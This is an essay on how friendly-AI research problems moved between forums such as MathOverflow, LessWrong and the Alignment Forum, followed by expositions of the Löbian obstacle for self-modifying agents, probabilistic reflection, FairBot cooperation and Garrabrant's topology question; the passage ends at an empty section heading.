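Anton Geraschenko, then a graduate student at Berkeley, started MathOverflow in 2009 with other young mathematicians there. He took the model from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, because he thought mathematicians also tend to reduce a difficulty to a smaller one. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011), the founders settled on the rule that a question should be specific, answerable and at research level, but not so hard that it amounts to a research programme. The site is therefore for lemmas, the small results used in a larger proof. In 2011, an answer typically came within an hour or two. Scott Morrison, a moderator who knew no number theory, posted two questions about it with a collaborator. They quickly found a third mathematician who was interested, and the discussion led to a paper.

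MathOverflow's help page, *What topics can I ask about here?*, rules out much of what friendly AI researchers would have wanted to do there. The site is not for discussion, and its software is meant to discourage it. Users may not announce results, ask others to check a proof, or simply ask for the solution to a well-known open problem. They may, however, describe such a problem, mention a previously proposed approach, and ask whether one part of it can be made to work. Vague questions, such as requests for a list of examples, occasionally get through, but the help page calls these extremely tricky to ask well and advises newcomers to stick to precise mathematics.

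Anyone can ask a question on MathOverflow, although the site is intended for professional mathematicians, graduate students and undergraduates doing research. Users must earn points before they can vote on or moderate other people's posts. In 2011, a vote in favour of a post earned its writer 10 points and an accepted answer earned 15. Users needed 15 points to vote for a post, 100 to vote against one, 3,000 to vote to close a question and 10,000 to delete a closed one. Terence Tao, a frequent user, found the system helpful for filtering out rubbish in a community too large for everyone to know each other.

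Most of the problems in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda would fail these rules. "How should a reasoner learn about a world that contains it?" has no specific answer until somebody defines the reasoner and says what counts as learning. But once Hutter and colleagues had defined their prior, anyone could have asked whether a computable method can approximate it. The Simons Foundation notes that mathematicians often ask each other over tea whether an object exists with one property but not another. Some friendly AI questions reach that form. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant asks whether a topological space with a certain property exists, and credits Qiaochu Yuan with asking the same question three years earlier.

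People can also post a question on MathOverflow without worrying whether it is important enough for a mathematician's time. Someone working on friendly AI can therefore leave out the AI and get help from a topologist who has never heard of the subject. But then nobody on the site will ask whether the question captures the concern about AI behind it, so the asker has to settle that before posting.

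The founders deliberately kept discussion out, and some early users resisted. Morrison recalled telling people that their topic belonged on a blog, and people replying, very reasonably, that they didn't have one. The moderators kept the rule and sent arguments about the site itself to a separate forum. Morrison thought the ban had helped attract so many excellent mathematicians, a lot of whom regarded social media as an enormous waste of time.

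### What open discussion adds, and what it loses

LessWrong let people post work they expected to be wrong. *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) posed two problems about programs, including whether two programs would cooperate, and offered a tentative proof for each answer. The writer had been studying the relevant logic for four days, thought the work was probably wrong or incomplete, and hoped someone else would find the correct answers. Nesov asked for the proofs to go on the site's wiki, and several readers worked through them. MathOverflow's rule against proof-checking would have excluded the post.

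Readers also pointed out problems with definitions. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) used Löb's theorem to prove one of its propositions. A commenter thought that a properly defined agent should not need the theorem there, and guessed that the writer had accidentally copied the asymmetric agent from the 2010 post instead of the symmetric one from a later post. In another thread, a reader noted that a poster relied on "logical expectations" without defining them exactly, so the poster could argue about what the agents would do but could not prove it. The reader thought this was a reasonable stage of research and encouraged the poster to go further.

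Writers sometimes pointed out weaknesses in their own work before readers did. *A model of UDT without proof limits* states that its agent would fail wherever a spurious proof was exponentially shorter than the intended one. The writer expected that somebody could construct such a case but had not found one. A reader wondered how soon a proof system can reach a contradiction, and later shared published papers on the subject. A post by cousin_it on self-fulfilling proofs describes the kind of case that worried the writer.

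People could do all of this without first agreeing on a problem. Someone had a partial definition, and others found what it left out. But it was hard to find out later what the group already knew.

Under a LessWrong post about whether a program that rewrites itself could ever approve a change, one commenter complained that the problem was hard to learn about, even though Yudkowsky considered it critical to friendly AI. People had to dig through seven-year-old messages on the SL4 mailing list and puzzle over points in papers that very capable people must already have thought about. They were still left with questions that somebody could probably have answered. The commenter was writing to one of the site's regulars on decision theory, and thought that in a sanely organised field this person would have heard these ideas many times.

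Two people in the same thread also disagreed about whether a problem was still open because they had different problems in mind. One suggested that Yudkowsky and a colleague might have solved an important problem and were keeping quiet about it. The other doubted this, because Yudkowsky kept telling everyone how important it was to solve. It turned out that the first person meant the problem of a reasoner that is part of its world, and the second meant the problem of a reasoner that changes itself.

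LessWrong later introduced tags, and its *Open Problems* tag lists more than forty posts from 2009 to 2025, including Muehlhauser's 2011 post of the same name. The tiling agents paper, which has 259 comments, appears alongside a question about human rationality and a newcomer's request for help getting a paper onto a preprint server. The list shows each post's score and number of comments but not whether anyone has solved the problem. MathOverflow makes this easier to track because each page holds one question. The asker can mark an answer as accepted, and if someone asks the same question again, another user links to the earlier page and closes the new one.

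### A forum that anyone could read

MIRI tried to hold discussions in public while limiting who could post. In December 2014, *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI* announced on LessWrong a new site where a relatively small group of people with relevant mathematical backgrounds could post and everyone else could read. This was more open than the closed email group on decision theory that many of the first users came from, but less open than LessWrong. One LessWrong reader was "somewhat sad" about the restriction and expected to go on posting in LessWrong's general discussion area.

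A reader, Sarunas, pointed out that MathOverflow, perhaps the largest and most successful mathematics forum on the internet, had a different policy. Sarunas argued that anyone who departs from what the industry leader does ought to have a clear idea why. MIRI replied that several people had already raised the example, and that the new forum's purpose differed from MathOverflow's in a number of ways, which it did not specify.

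MathOverflow can let strangers in because its questions are precise enough for other strangers to tell a good answer from a bad one. A forum that also takes half-stated problems lacks this check, so its readers have to judge whether a line of thought is worth their time. But that is a better reason to limit who can start a thread than to limit who can comment. On LessWrong, people using pseudonyms found many of the mistakes without needing anyone to vouch for them first.

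Another commenter objected to the emphasis on mathematics, arguing that MIRI was neglecting people who were good at computer science or philosophy and so spent its time on systems that no computer could run. The reply was that contributors had to be concise and precise but did not have to be professional mathematicians.

MIRI made the announcement mainly to ask for help naming the forum. It wanted to avoid words like "friendly" and "normative", which might suggest that it thought of AI as a kind of person, hated technology or did moral philosophy. It proposed seven names, four of which contained "exploratory". One reader thought that word would puzzle anyone who had not read a particular paper. A postdoc in differential geometry said that "engineering", used in one of the names, would turn them away, and suspected that many other pure mathematicians would feel the same. MIRI chose "Intelligent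 Agent Foundations Forum" from its list.

One reader asked why MIRI did not add a technical section to LessWrong instead. Someone answered that LessWrong's mixed reputation might put off mainstream researchers. When the forum opened, a LessWrong post explained that academics who followed a link to the decision theory had wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. In the December thread, someone had predicted that a new address would not help much, since hostile critics would point out the connection to LessWrong.

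At first the forum was even more closed than the announcement had suggested. According to *Welcome!*, its first post, only invited people could post or comment, and outsiders would probably have to wait until early 2015. The administrators planned to admit more people in tiers after that, which they compared to MathOverflow's system of privileges, so Sarunas's example had some influence. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) launched the site publicly on 18 March, and *Welcome new contributors* opened it to more contributors. By April, MIRI could point newcomers to three digest posts that summarised much of the forum's work from before the launch, which partly addressed the old complaint about the mailing list.

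The tiers still hindered discussion. Under Garrabrant's open problem, a user called Dacyn posted a proof about a variant of the question. Alex Mennen found a counterexample to it, and Dacyn tried again. Mennen could not reply to one of Dacyn's comments and had to start a new one. Dacyn noticed that the comment appeared deleted to anyone not logged in. Mennen eventually worked out that the software collapsed new users' comments and blocked replies to them until someone gave them a "Like". He called these "bad features". By then Dacyn had repaired the proof, which was one of the most substantial contributions in the thread. Mennen thought it looked correct and would work in more cases than Dacyn had claimed.

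### The Alignment Forum

In July 2018, Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* introduced a replacement for the older site, which was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. The older site was also built around one approach to the subject, and the field of AI had changed enough that a broader forum seemed worthwhile. Arnold thought that much of LessWrong's value came from technical discussions that newcomers could find and join, but that a "semi-private" forum would serve some of researchers' needs better. The new forum officially launched on 29 October, according to an EA Forum wiki entry (2020).

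The founders restricted membership more than MathOverflow ever had. The forum started with between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at a few organisations and their collaborators, and the founders did not expect that number to grow quickly. Everyone else was to begin on LessWrong, where they could get feedback and improve. LessWrong thus became the route to membership, whereas MIRI had set up its own forum partly to keep some distance from LessWrong. Outsiders could contribute on LessWrong without anyone's approval, but they had to be noticed before they could join the members' discussion.

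| | MathOverflow | LessWrong | Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Precise questions from current mathematical research | Almost anything, including half-formed ideas | Technical work on MIRI's agenda and related problems | Technical alignment research of many kinds |
| Who can post | Anyone, with more powers for those who earn points | Anyone | Invited members at first, then others in tiers | Members; others start on LessWrong |
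| How people judge answers | Votes, and the asker's choice of an accepted answer | Votes and argument in the comments | Members' comments and Likes | Votes and argument in the comments |
| How it keeps knowledge | One page per question, with links from duplicates | Threads, a wiki and tags | Threads and digest posts | Threads |

### Matching the venue to the stage

The few cases all suggest that a problem that is still a worry or a partial definition belongs on an open discussion site, because nobody can predict who will notice what the definition leaves out. LessWrong worked well for this in 2010 and 2012, with proofs that were only a few days old. A research forum becomes useful when there is a definition to build on and the remaining work takes patience. Stuart Armstrong posted an outline of a solution to Garrabrant's problem and asked whether anyone could see a flaw before he spent time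 on the details. He later added a note at the top that the idea was wrong and linked to the reason. The attempts in that thread span about three years. It would be unfair to compare this with MathOverflow's two-hour answers, since MathOverflow's rules exclude problems of that size, but it would be the natural place to ask about a single step that somebody was stuck on.

Problems do not always move through these stages in order. In the December 2014 thread, a defender of MIRI's approach described progress as a zigzag between philosophy and mathematics. Hutter went from philosophy to mathematics when he turned his intuitions about intelligence into the equation for AIXI. Yudkowsky's objections to AIXI then returned to informal questions, such as whether real intelligence could lack any understanding of itself. The defender thought MIRI should mostly move toward mathematics, but sometimes check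 whether its formal results were bringing it closer to its informal goals.

Garrabrant's problem shows why a research forum has to allow for this even when the statement is exact. Dacyn first replied, "I think you are asking the wrong question," and argued that the problem used a notion of continuity that rarely suits real situations, where people want a small change in the input to make only a small change in the output. Mennen defended the original notion because it was closer to what a computer can calculate. They argued about whether the statement was faithful in the same comments in which they corrected each other's proofs.

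## How did trust in a successor become a question of logic?

The worry that an AI might lose its goals when it rewrites itself took much longer to become an exact problem than Garrabrant's, which was exact from the day he posted it. Most of the work of making it exact is in the tiling agents paper, which Yudkowsky wrote with Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google. Agents "tile" if they approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others, so that the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the research at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, working with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at the first workshop.

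Researchers first had to define what it means for an agent to "approve" a successor. They used a proof-based agent, whose reasons for acting are completely explicit. Let T be the theory in which it searches for proofs, and let G be its goal, for example that a certain vault stays shut. The agent takes an action only if T proves "if I take this action, then G". Suppose it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule with the same T and G.

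1. By its own rule, the parent needs a proof in T of "if I switch on the successor, then G".
2. The parent does not know what the successor will do. It does know that the successor takes an action b only if T proves "if the successor takes b, then G". Call that sentence P(b).
3. So for every action b, the parent has to get from "T proves P(b)" to P(b) itself. T must therefore prove □P(b) → P(b), where □ means "T proves".
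4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P(b) as well.

T would therefore have to prove P(b) for every action open to the successor, including unlocking the vault. It would have to prove that if the successor unlocks the vault, the vault stays shut. The successor looks for this kind of proof, so its rule would then let it unlock the vault. A sound theory, which proves only true sentences, does not prove such sentences, so a parent with a sound theory can't approve the successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

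This distrust is strange because the parent doesn't doubt the successor's goals or competence. The parent relies on T for every decision, yet it can't prove the general statement that T is reliable.

The parent could avoid the problem by predicting each of the successor's actions and checking it in advance. But people want an AI to build a better AI because the better one will find actions the first could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a parent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. They named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The obstacle also affects an agent that never builds a successor, since leaving itself switched on means trusting its own later decisions.

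### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the parent a stronger theory. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, and Löb's theorem does not interfere because the two theories differ. But each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent. A parent that started with a hundred such assumptions, each about the theory before it, could have a hundred generations of successors, but the last could not approve another.

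Herreshoff found an infinite chain of theories in which each theory trusts the next. It uses a property that can be proved in arithmetic for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, such as "n is not the code of a proof that set theory contradicts itself". The nth theory includes the assumption "if n has the property, then everything the next theory proves is true". A routine check within the nth theory shows that n has the property, so the theory can conclude that everything the next one proves is true.

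The drawback is that these theories prove something that is almost certainly false. If every n had the property, each theory in the chain would prove the next one trustworthy, without end, and an argument based on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem derives a contradiction from this. Each theory therefore proves that some n lacks the property, which in this example means that set theory is inconsistent.

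The same fault can affect an agent's actions as well as its beliefs about set theory, as Yudkowsky showed in 2013 with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, no matter when or by whom. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so it can safely leave the button alone for now. Every later successor reasons the same way, so they all prove that the button will be pressed, but none of them ever presses it.

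Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the obstacle in LessWrong posts, contributed a method that proves nothing false. It adds to arithmetic a symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. The theory assumes that if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. If κ is 0, this assumption has no effect. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the assumption is true when κ is 6, and so is everything the theory proves. The same reasoning, starting from 0, covers every whole number.

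The agent's goal now has to mention κ, for instance "nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps". If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. Otherwise, it checks the present step itself. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong for κ steps from then on, and the assumption lets it conclude that nothing goes wrong for the first κ − 1 of them. Adding the present step gives the κ steps that the parent's goal requires. The successor can use the same theory and the same argument for its own successor, so the theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next.

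This works only for goals that can be divided into finite stretches of time. The agent can't prove that things will go well forever, and κ corresponds to nothing in the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought they had avoided the obstacle by technical means but had only partly dealt with the puzzle behind it. They also worked mostly with agents in deterministic worlds. Their extension to probabilities was very crude, and they left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is uncertain.

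### Replacing proof with probability

Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, had already raised the more radical possibility that a system could contain a definition of its own *probabilities*. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent language of the usual kind can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that March the draft that Christiano had written with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, and described it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

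Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains the idea with a variant of the liar paradox: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 29%, it is true and you know it, so you should have assigned it 100%. If you assign it 30% or more, it is false, so you should have assigned it 0%. A system that knows its own probabilities exactly therefore cannot consistently assign the statement any probability.

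Christiano's solution was to let the system know its probabilities as precisely as you like, but never exactly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, the reflection principle requires:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The first P is the probability that the system assigns. The P with the quoted 'φ' is a symbol for that probability in the system's own language. Suppose the system gives the statement exactly 30%. It must be certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and likewise for any narrower range with 30% strictly inside it. It does not have to be certain which side of 30% the probability is on. It can give a 30% chance to the probability being very slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to it being very slightly over. The statement is true if the probability is under 30%, so the statement gets 30%.

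A graph shows why this works. The horizontal axis is the probability that the system assigns to the statement, and the vertical axis is the probability that the principle then allows it to assign. The only permitted value is 100% to the left of 30% and 0% to the right. Every value is permitted at 30%, which gives a vertical line joining the two levels. A consistent answer is a point where both probabilities are equal, so it must lie on the diagonal, which crosses the vertical line at 30%. If the system had to know its probability exactly, the vertical line would disappear and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting a permitted value.

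The proof does the same for every sentence at once. Each complete assignment of probabilities determines a set of assignments that would describe it correctly, in the sense of the reflection principle. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set if, roughly, the sets have no gaps and don't jump suddenly as the assignment changes. The small uncertainty in the principle ensures that the sets meet these conditions.

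According to Yudkowsky, Christiano came to the workshop that produced this result with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem. The four of them then spent the week proving that successive versions either could not work or would not give a self-modifying AI. They found something promising the day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky believed that without the AI problem to motivate them, they would have produced only more impossibility results.

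He also said that the four had shown that a suitable assignment exists, but not how to compute one, and that they had not worked through a case of an agent using one to approve a successor. He said that nobody could call the Löbian obstacle resolved until both were available, so in March 2013 their original question was still open, although they had a new theorem in logic.

### What readers found

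The draft got a more thorough reading than most, and the mathematician John Baez wrote about it twice. On LessWrong, a commenter objected that the main theorem, as stated, was trivial, because giving every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The commenter was right, since a missing prime mark had limited the theorem to sentences that never mention the system's probabilities. The proof was for the stronger statement, and the reply explained why that one is not trivial. It also covers sentences such as G, which is true exactly when G's probability is below one half. If G has probability 0, the system is certain that G's probability is below one half, so G should have probability 1. If G has probability 1, the system is certain that G's probability is not below one half, so G should have probability 0.

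Readers caught smaller mistakes elsewhere. In the comments on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, one reader noticed that the post's liar sentence said that it was true, when it should have said that it was false, and two readers worked out a replacement for one of the axioms.

The important question for AI was whether Löb's theorem would return in another form. Stuart Armstrong argued in April 2013 that the theorem itself does not. A probabilistic version might be that if a system proves "if Q has probability of at least 90%, then Q", it also proves Q. Let Q be "0 = 1". A system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can prove that "0 = 1" has a probability below 90%. It can therefore prove the "if" sentence, because the condition is false. The probabilistic version would then imply that the system proves 0 = 1, so it can't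 hold for any consistent system of this kind. The same argument doesn't refute the ordinary theorem, because a consistent theory can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof.

That removed the obvious barrier to trusting a successor but did not produce an agent that trusts one. A reader of the 2013 post who tried to build such an agent ran into the five-and-ten problem again. In the reader's example, G is true exactly when its probability is below 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays $5. G ends up with a probability of 10%, so A is worth $9 on average. But an agent that is certain to choose B can believe, without violating any condition of Christiano's theory, that G would probably be true if it chose A, so it takes the $5. Someone else had found similar cases and concluded that the reflection principle was too weak for agents that choose this way,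 because it places no conditions on what they believe about actions they will not take.

The principle had a second drawback. A number that is below 30% yet within every ordinary margin of it is not an ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits the result to Fallenstein, proves that any system meeting the principle must give all of its probability to non-standard models of arithmetic. These models obey the usual axioms but also contain "whole numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and all the rest. The system is therefore certain that such extra numbers exist. This resembles the false belief in Herreshoff's chain, though the post also describes a looser kind of probability measure that meets a modified principle.

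*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a research forum post that grew out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein, most directly answers whether the obstacle returns. It separates the reflection principle stated about the system from the same principle written as a sentence inside the system. A system can satisfy either one, but people already knew that it can't satisfy the first while being certain of the second. The post proves that it can't give the second any positive probability if the sentence also states that the system's probabilities are coherent. This ended a hope that the system could start with a little confidence in its own reliability and build on it.

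So the system gets every individual case right but has to reject the general rule. This is close to the position of the parent that relied on T and could not prove T reliable, though the problem is milder. A commenter asked about a version that allows a small fixed error, and the reply showed that each instance of it follows from the original principle. People doubted whether the system could believe all the instances at once. They thought Christiano had a proof that it could not, but a further comment suggested that the proof might cover only a slightly stronger statement, and asked somebody to check and write it up.

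Others were still looking for a positive result a year later. After a local workshop in the summer of 2014, qmaurmann returned to the draft in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), looking for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would settle how the system treats a sentence that asserts its own truth.

### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem makes unwanted sentences provable in the successor problem, but the April 2013 workshop also produced a result in which the theorem makes a desired sentence provable. The result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

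People already knew that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. But this is fragile, because a program that differs by a single comment is no longer an exact copy. LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Bárász, Christiano and Herreshoff studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

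The outcome is less clear when FairBot plays another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as though each proof might depend on the other, and neither would ever be found. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates".

1. From the source code, A is true exactly when B is provable, and B is true exactly when A is provable.
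2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. The programs' own theory can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Both programs find proofs, and both cooperate.

Different people can write the two programs in different programming languages, because the argument uses only the rule the programs follow. The argument was disastrous for the vault, because no proof can keep a vault shut once somebody has unlocked it, but it is harmless here because a proof that the FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate.

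This result grew out of LessWrong threads such as the 2010 one on whether two programs would cooperate. Workshop participants turned these discussions into a general theory. They also described PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with FairBot but, unlike FairBot, takes advantage of opponents that cooperate with everybody.

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, however, which no real program can do. Critch, working alone, limited the search to proofs no longer than k, so the program defects unless it finds one showing that its opponent cooperates. Two identical copies of this program cooperate with each other, but Critch has said that dozens of experts guessed wrong at first when he asked what they would do. Since identical programs in identical positions must make the same choice, the wrong guess is that both defect. That guess is natural because checking that the opponent cooperates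 would apparently require following its whole search, which can't fit into a proof as short as the ones it is searching through.

But the proof can reason about the search in general, as in the five steps above, without following it, and k appears in the proof only as a number. Even a huge number takes few symbols to write, so as k increases, the proof that both programs cooperate grows far more slowly than the limit. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem makes this precise by showing that beyond some value of k, the proof fits within the limit and the two programs cooperate.

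In 2023, researcher James Payor found a shorter route. He noticed that if a theory proves "if it is provable that □x → x, then x", it also proves x. His argument needs no self-referring sentence. If x is true, then □x → x is true, so if x is provable, □x → x is also provable, and x follows by the assumption. This proves □x → x. Since □x → x is now known to be provable, the assumption gives x. A group of programs can use this result by cooperating whenever they can prove "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate".

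### The successor problem after the workshops

Demski has kept working on tiling. In *Seeking collaborators*, written in late 2024, he said he knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and still did. He thought this was partly because many people expected powerful AI too soon for such theoretical work to help. He had also "lost interest in the Löbian approach". He thought it made more sense to prove that a whole system has some safety property and keeps it than to demand a proof for each action. He still expected reasoning like FairBot's to matter for cooperation, and hoped that Payor's lemma could replace Löb's theorem there.

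To study trust between agents that reason with probabilities, researchers first needed a way for such an agent to represent itself. Christiano's 2013 construction was one, and Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed another at MIRI, called the reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Demski objects that an agent with such a device can trust a successor because it can foresee everything the successor will do. The Vingean principle rules that out as a solution.

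In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Armstrong's observation that probabilistic agents escape Löb's theorem. They say Armstrong gave no positive results, and they sketch several for agents that use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

In Dai's later version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the outset, with a response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on what an agent does. A world that gave agents lower payoffs for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. In a fair world, a plan that involves rewriting yourself has the same payoff as a plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to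 prefer the rewriting. The proof takes a few lines, but they find it unsatisfying because the agent decides everything at the start, so no agent ever has to trust another.

Dai's original version decides each response separately, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose you ask such an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it would have good reason to rewrite itself.

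Their main theorem therefore assumes that such traps are absent. It also assumes, among other things, that the agent knows it will follow its decision rule later, without knowing which action the rule will select. Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Unlike the first theorem, this one meets the Vingean principle, but two of its assumptions are severe. Each act of self-modification may change only one future response, and the agent has to judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

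An agent with limited computing power can't do that. Logical induction, which uses a market of simulated traders, is a natural place to look for a remedy. Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on it, and he and his co-authors list further conditions that they conjecture would give a better one. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he recounts that after he gave a talk on his theorems, Garrabrant became excited about letting different instances of an agent communicate, and that he went on to pursue the idea.

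*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later manuscript, relaxes the chess assumption by letting the agent misjudge its future choice by some amount, and traces the error through the 2025 proof. The error enters at a single step and reaches the conclusion without growing, so an agent that is slightly wrong can have at most a slight preference for modifying itself. The manuscript then argues that the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that keeps learning from its results. One version of this argument assumes that what the agent does in one situation gives it no information about what it will do in another, and a different version assumes that the agent keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often.

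The problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed is therefore still open in 2026, but Löb's theorem is no longer the main difficulty. The main difficulty now is explaining how an agent that can't think everything through could have good reason to trust decisions it hasn't made yet. The restriction to changing one response at a time also remains. A second restriction bears more directly on the original worry, because the 2025 theorem and the later manuscript both describe an agent that modifies itself and keeps using the same set of estimates. If the agent builds a successor that learns separately, there are two sets of estimates, and according to the manuscript, part of its proof would have to be rewritten to compare them.

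## How did a question about agents become a question in topology?

An agent that decides whether to trust a successor is reasoning about another agent, and programs like FairBot reason about each other. In March 2017, Garrabrant asked whether a population of such agents could include a member for every reasonable way of responding to its own members. With a few assumptions about what an agent is, he turned this into a question in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies continuity.

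Suppose an agent makes an observation and then takes either action A or action B, and that it can choose at random. Its policy is a function that assigns each possible observation a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the agent takes A. Garrabrant assumed that policies are continuous, which means the probability never jumps when the observation changes very slightly.

Continuity requires some notion of which observations are close to each other. A topological space is a set with such a notion, in a general form that does not require measured distances. If Y is the space of possible observations, the space of all policies is the space of continuous functions from Y to the interval [0,1], written [0,1]^Y.

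Now suppose that each agent observes one other agent and nothing else. The space of observations is then the same as the space of agents, X, and every policy is a member of [0,1]^X. Garrabrant wanted two more things:

- A small change in an agent should make only a small change in its policy, so the function from agents to policies has to be continuous.
- Every continuous policy should belong to at least one agent, so the function has to be surjective, or "onto".

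The problem is therefore whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X.

Garrabrant describes the problem as an infinite table for people who would rather not think about the topology of a space of functions. The table has a row and a column for every agent, and the entry in row x and column y is the probability that x takes action A when it observes y. The entries have to vary continuously with x and y, and every continuous function of y has to appear as a row.

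A LessWrong reader objected that continuity rules out some sensible behaviour. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the coins match. If that player observes an opponent who shows heads slightly more than half the time, the best response is always to show heads, but it switches abruptly to always showing tails once the opponent shows heads slightly less than half the time. No agent in X can have a policy that jumps like this. But if Garrabrant had allowed every policy, including those that jump, the answer to his question would have been an immediate no.

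### Lawvere's theorem

The reason is a theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. According to the entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* in nLab, a mathematics wiki, the theorem covers the arguments behind Cantor's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the proof that no program can decide which programs halt.

A fixed point of a function g is an input b that g leaves unchanged, so that g(b) = b. Suppose the entries of a table come from a set or space B, and every permitted function from the column labels to B appears as a row. Then, by Lawvere's theorem, every permitted function from B to itself has a fixed point. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, proves the version for sets in a few lines. Write E(x, y) for the entry in row x and column y, and let g be any permitted function from B to B.

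1. Go down the diagonal of the table, where the row and the column have the same label, and apply g to each entry. This gives a new function, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Since every permitted function appears as a row, h does too. Call that row a, so that E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x.
3. Let x be a itself. Then E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The permitted functions can be the continuous functions, the computable functions, or all functions, as long as h is permitted whenever g is. For agents, a is the agent that looks at any agent, works out how that agent would respond to a copy of itself, and applies g to the answer.

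People mostly use the theorem in reverse, to show that no such table can exist when some permitted g has no fixed point. Cantor's theorem is the case where the entries are "true" and "false" and g swaps them. Higuchi shows that when every function is permitted, the table exists only if B has exactly one element, because with two or more elements some g always has no fixed point. This is why the answer would be no if policies could be discontinuous.

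The theorem also shows that a close variant of Garrabrant's problem has no solution. In this variant, a circle replaces the interval [0,1], so each agent responds with a direction instead of a probability. Rotating the circle by 90 degrees is continuous and moves every point, so no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to the circle. Garrabrant recommends this as a quick check on any proposed solution, since a construction that would work just as well for a circle must contain a mistake.

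But a continuous function from [0,1] to itself always has a fixed point. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The conclusion of Lawvere's theorem is therefore already known to be true here, and there is no contradiction. Garrabrant mentions that people often guess at first that a diagonal argument must rule out such an X, and explains that the standard one does not apply.

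He also had a purely mathematical reason to hope for a positive answer. Decision theorists rely on two families of fixed-point theorems. Lawvere's family includes Löb's theorem and the cooperation of FairBots. People use theorems from Brouwer's family, which includes Kakutani's theorem, to prove that games have equilibria and that logical inductors exist. With a suitable X, one could prove the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem directly from Lawvere's, which would connect the two families.

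It matters that every policy appears exactly. In an example from nLab, the columns are the whole numbers and the entries are points on a circle. Some countable list of rows comes as close as you like to every possible row on any finite number of columns. So if approximating every policy in this sense were enough, the whole numbers could serve as the space of agents, even for the circle. Lawvere's proof fails there because it needs a row exactly equal to h.

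### An old question with a misleading gap

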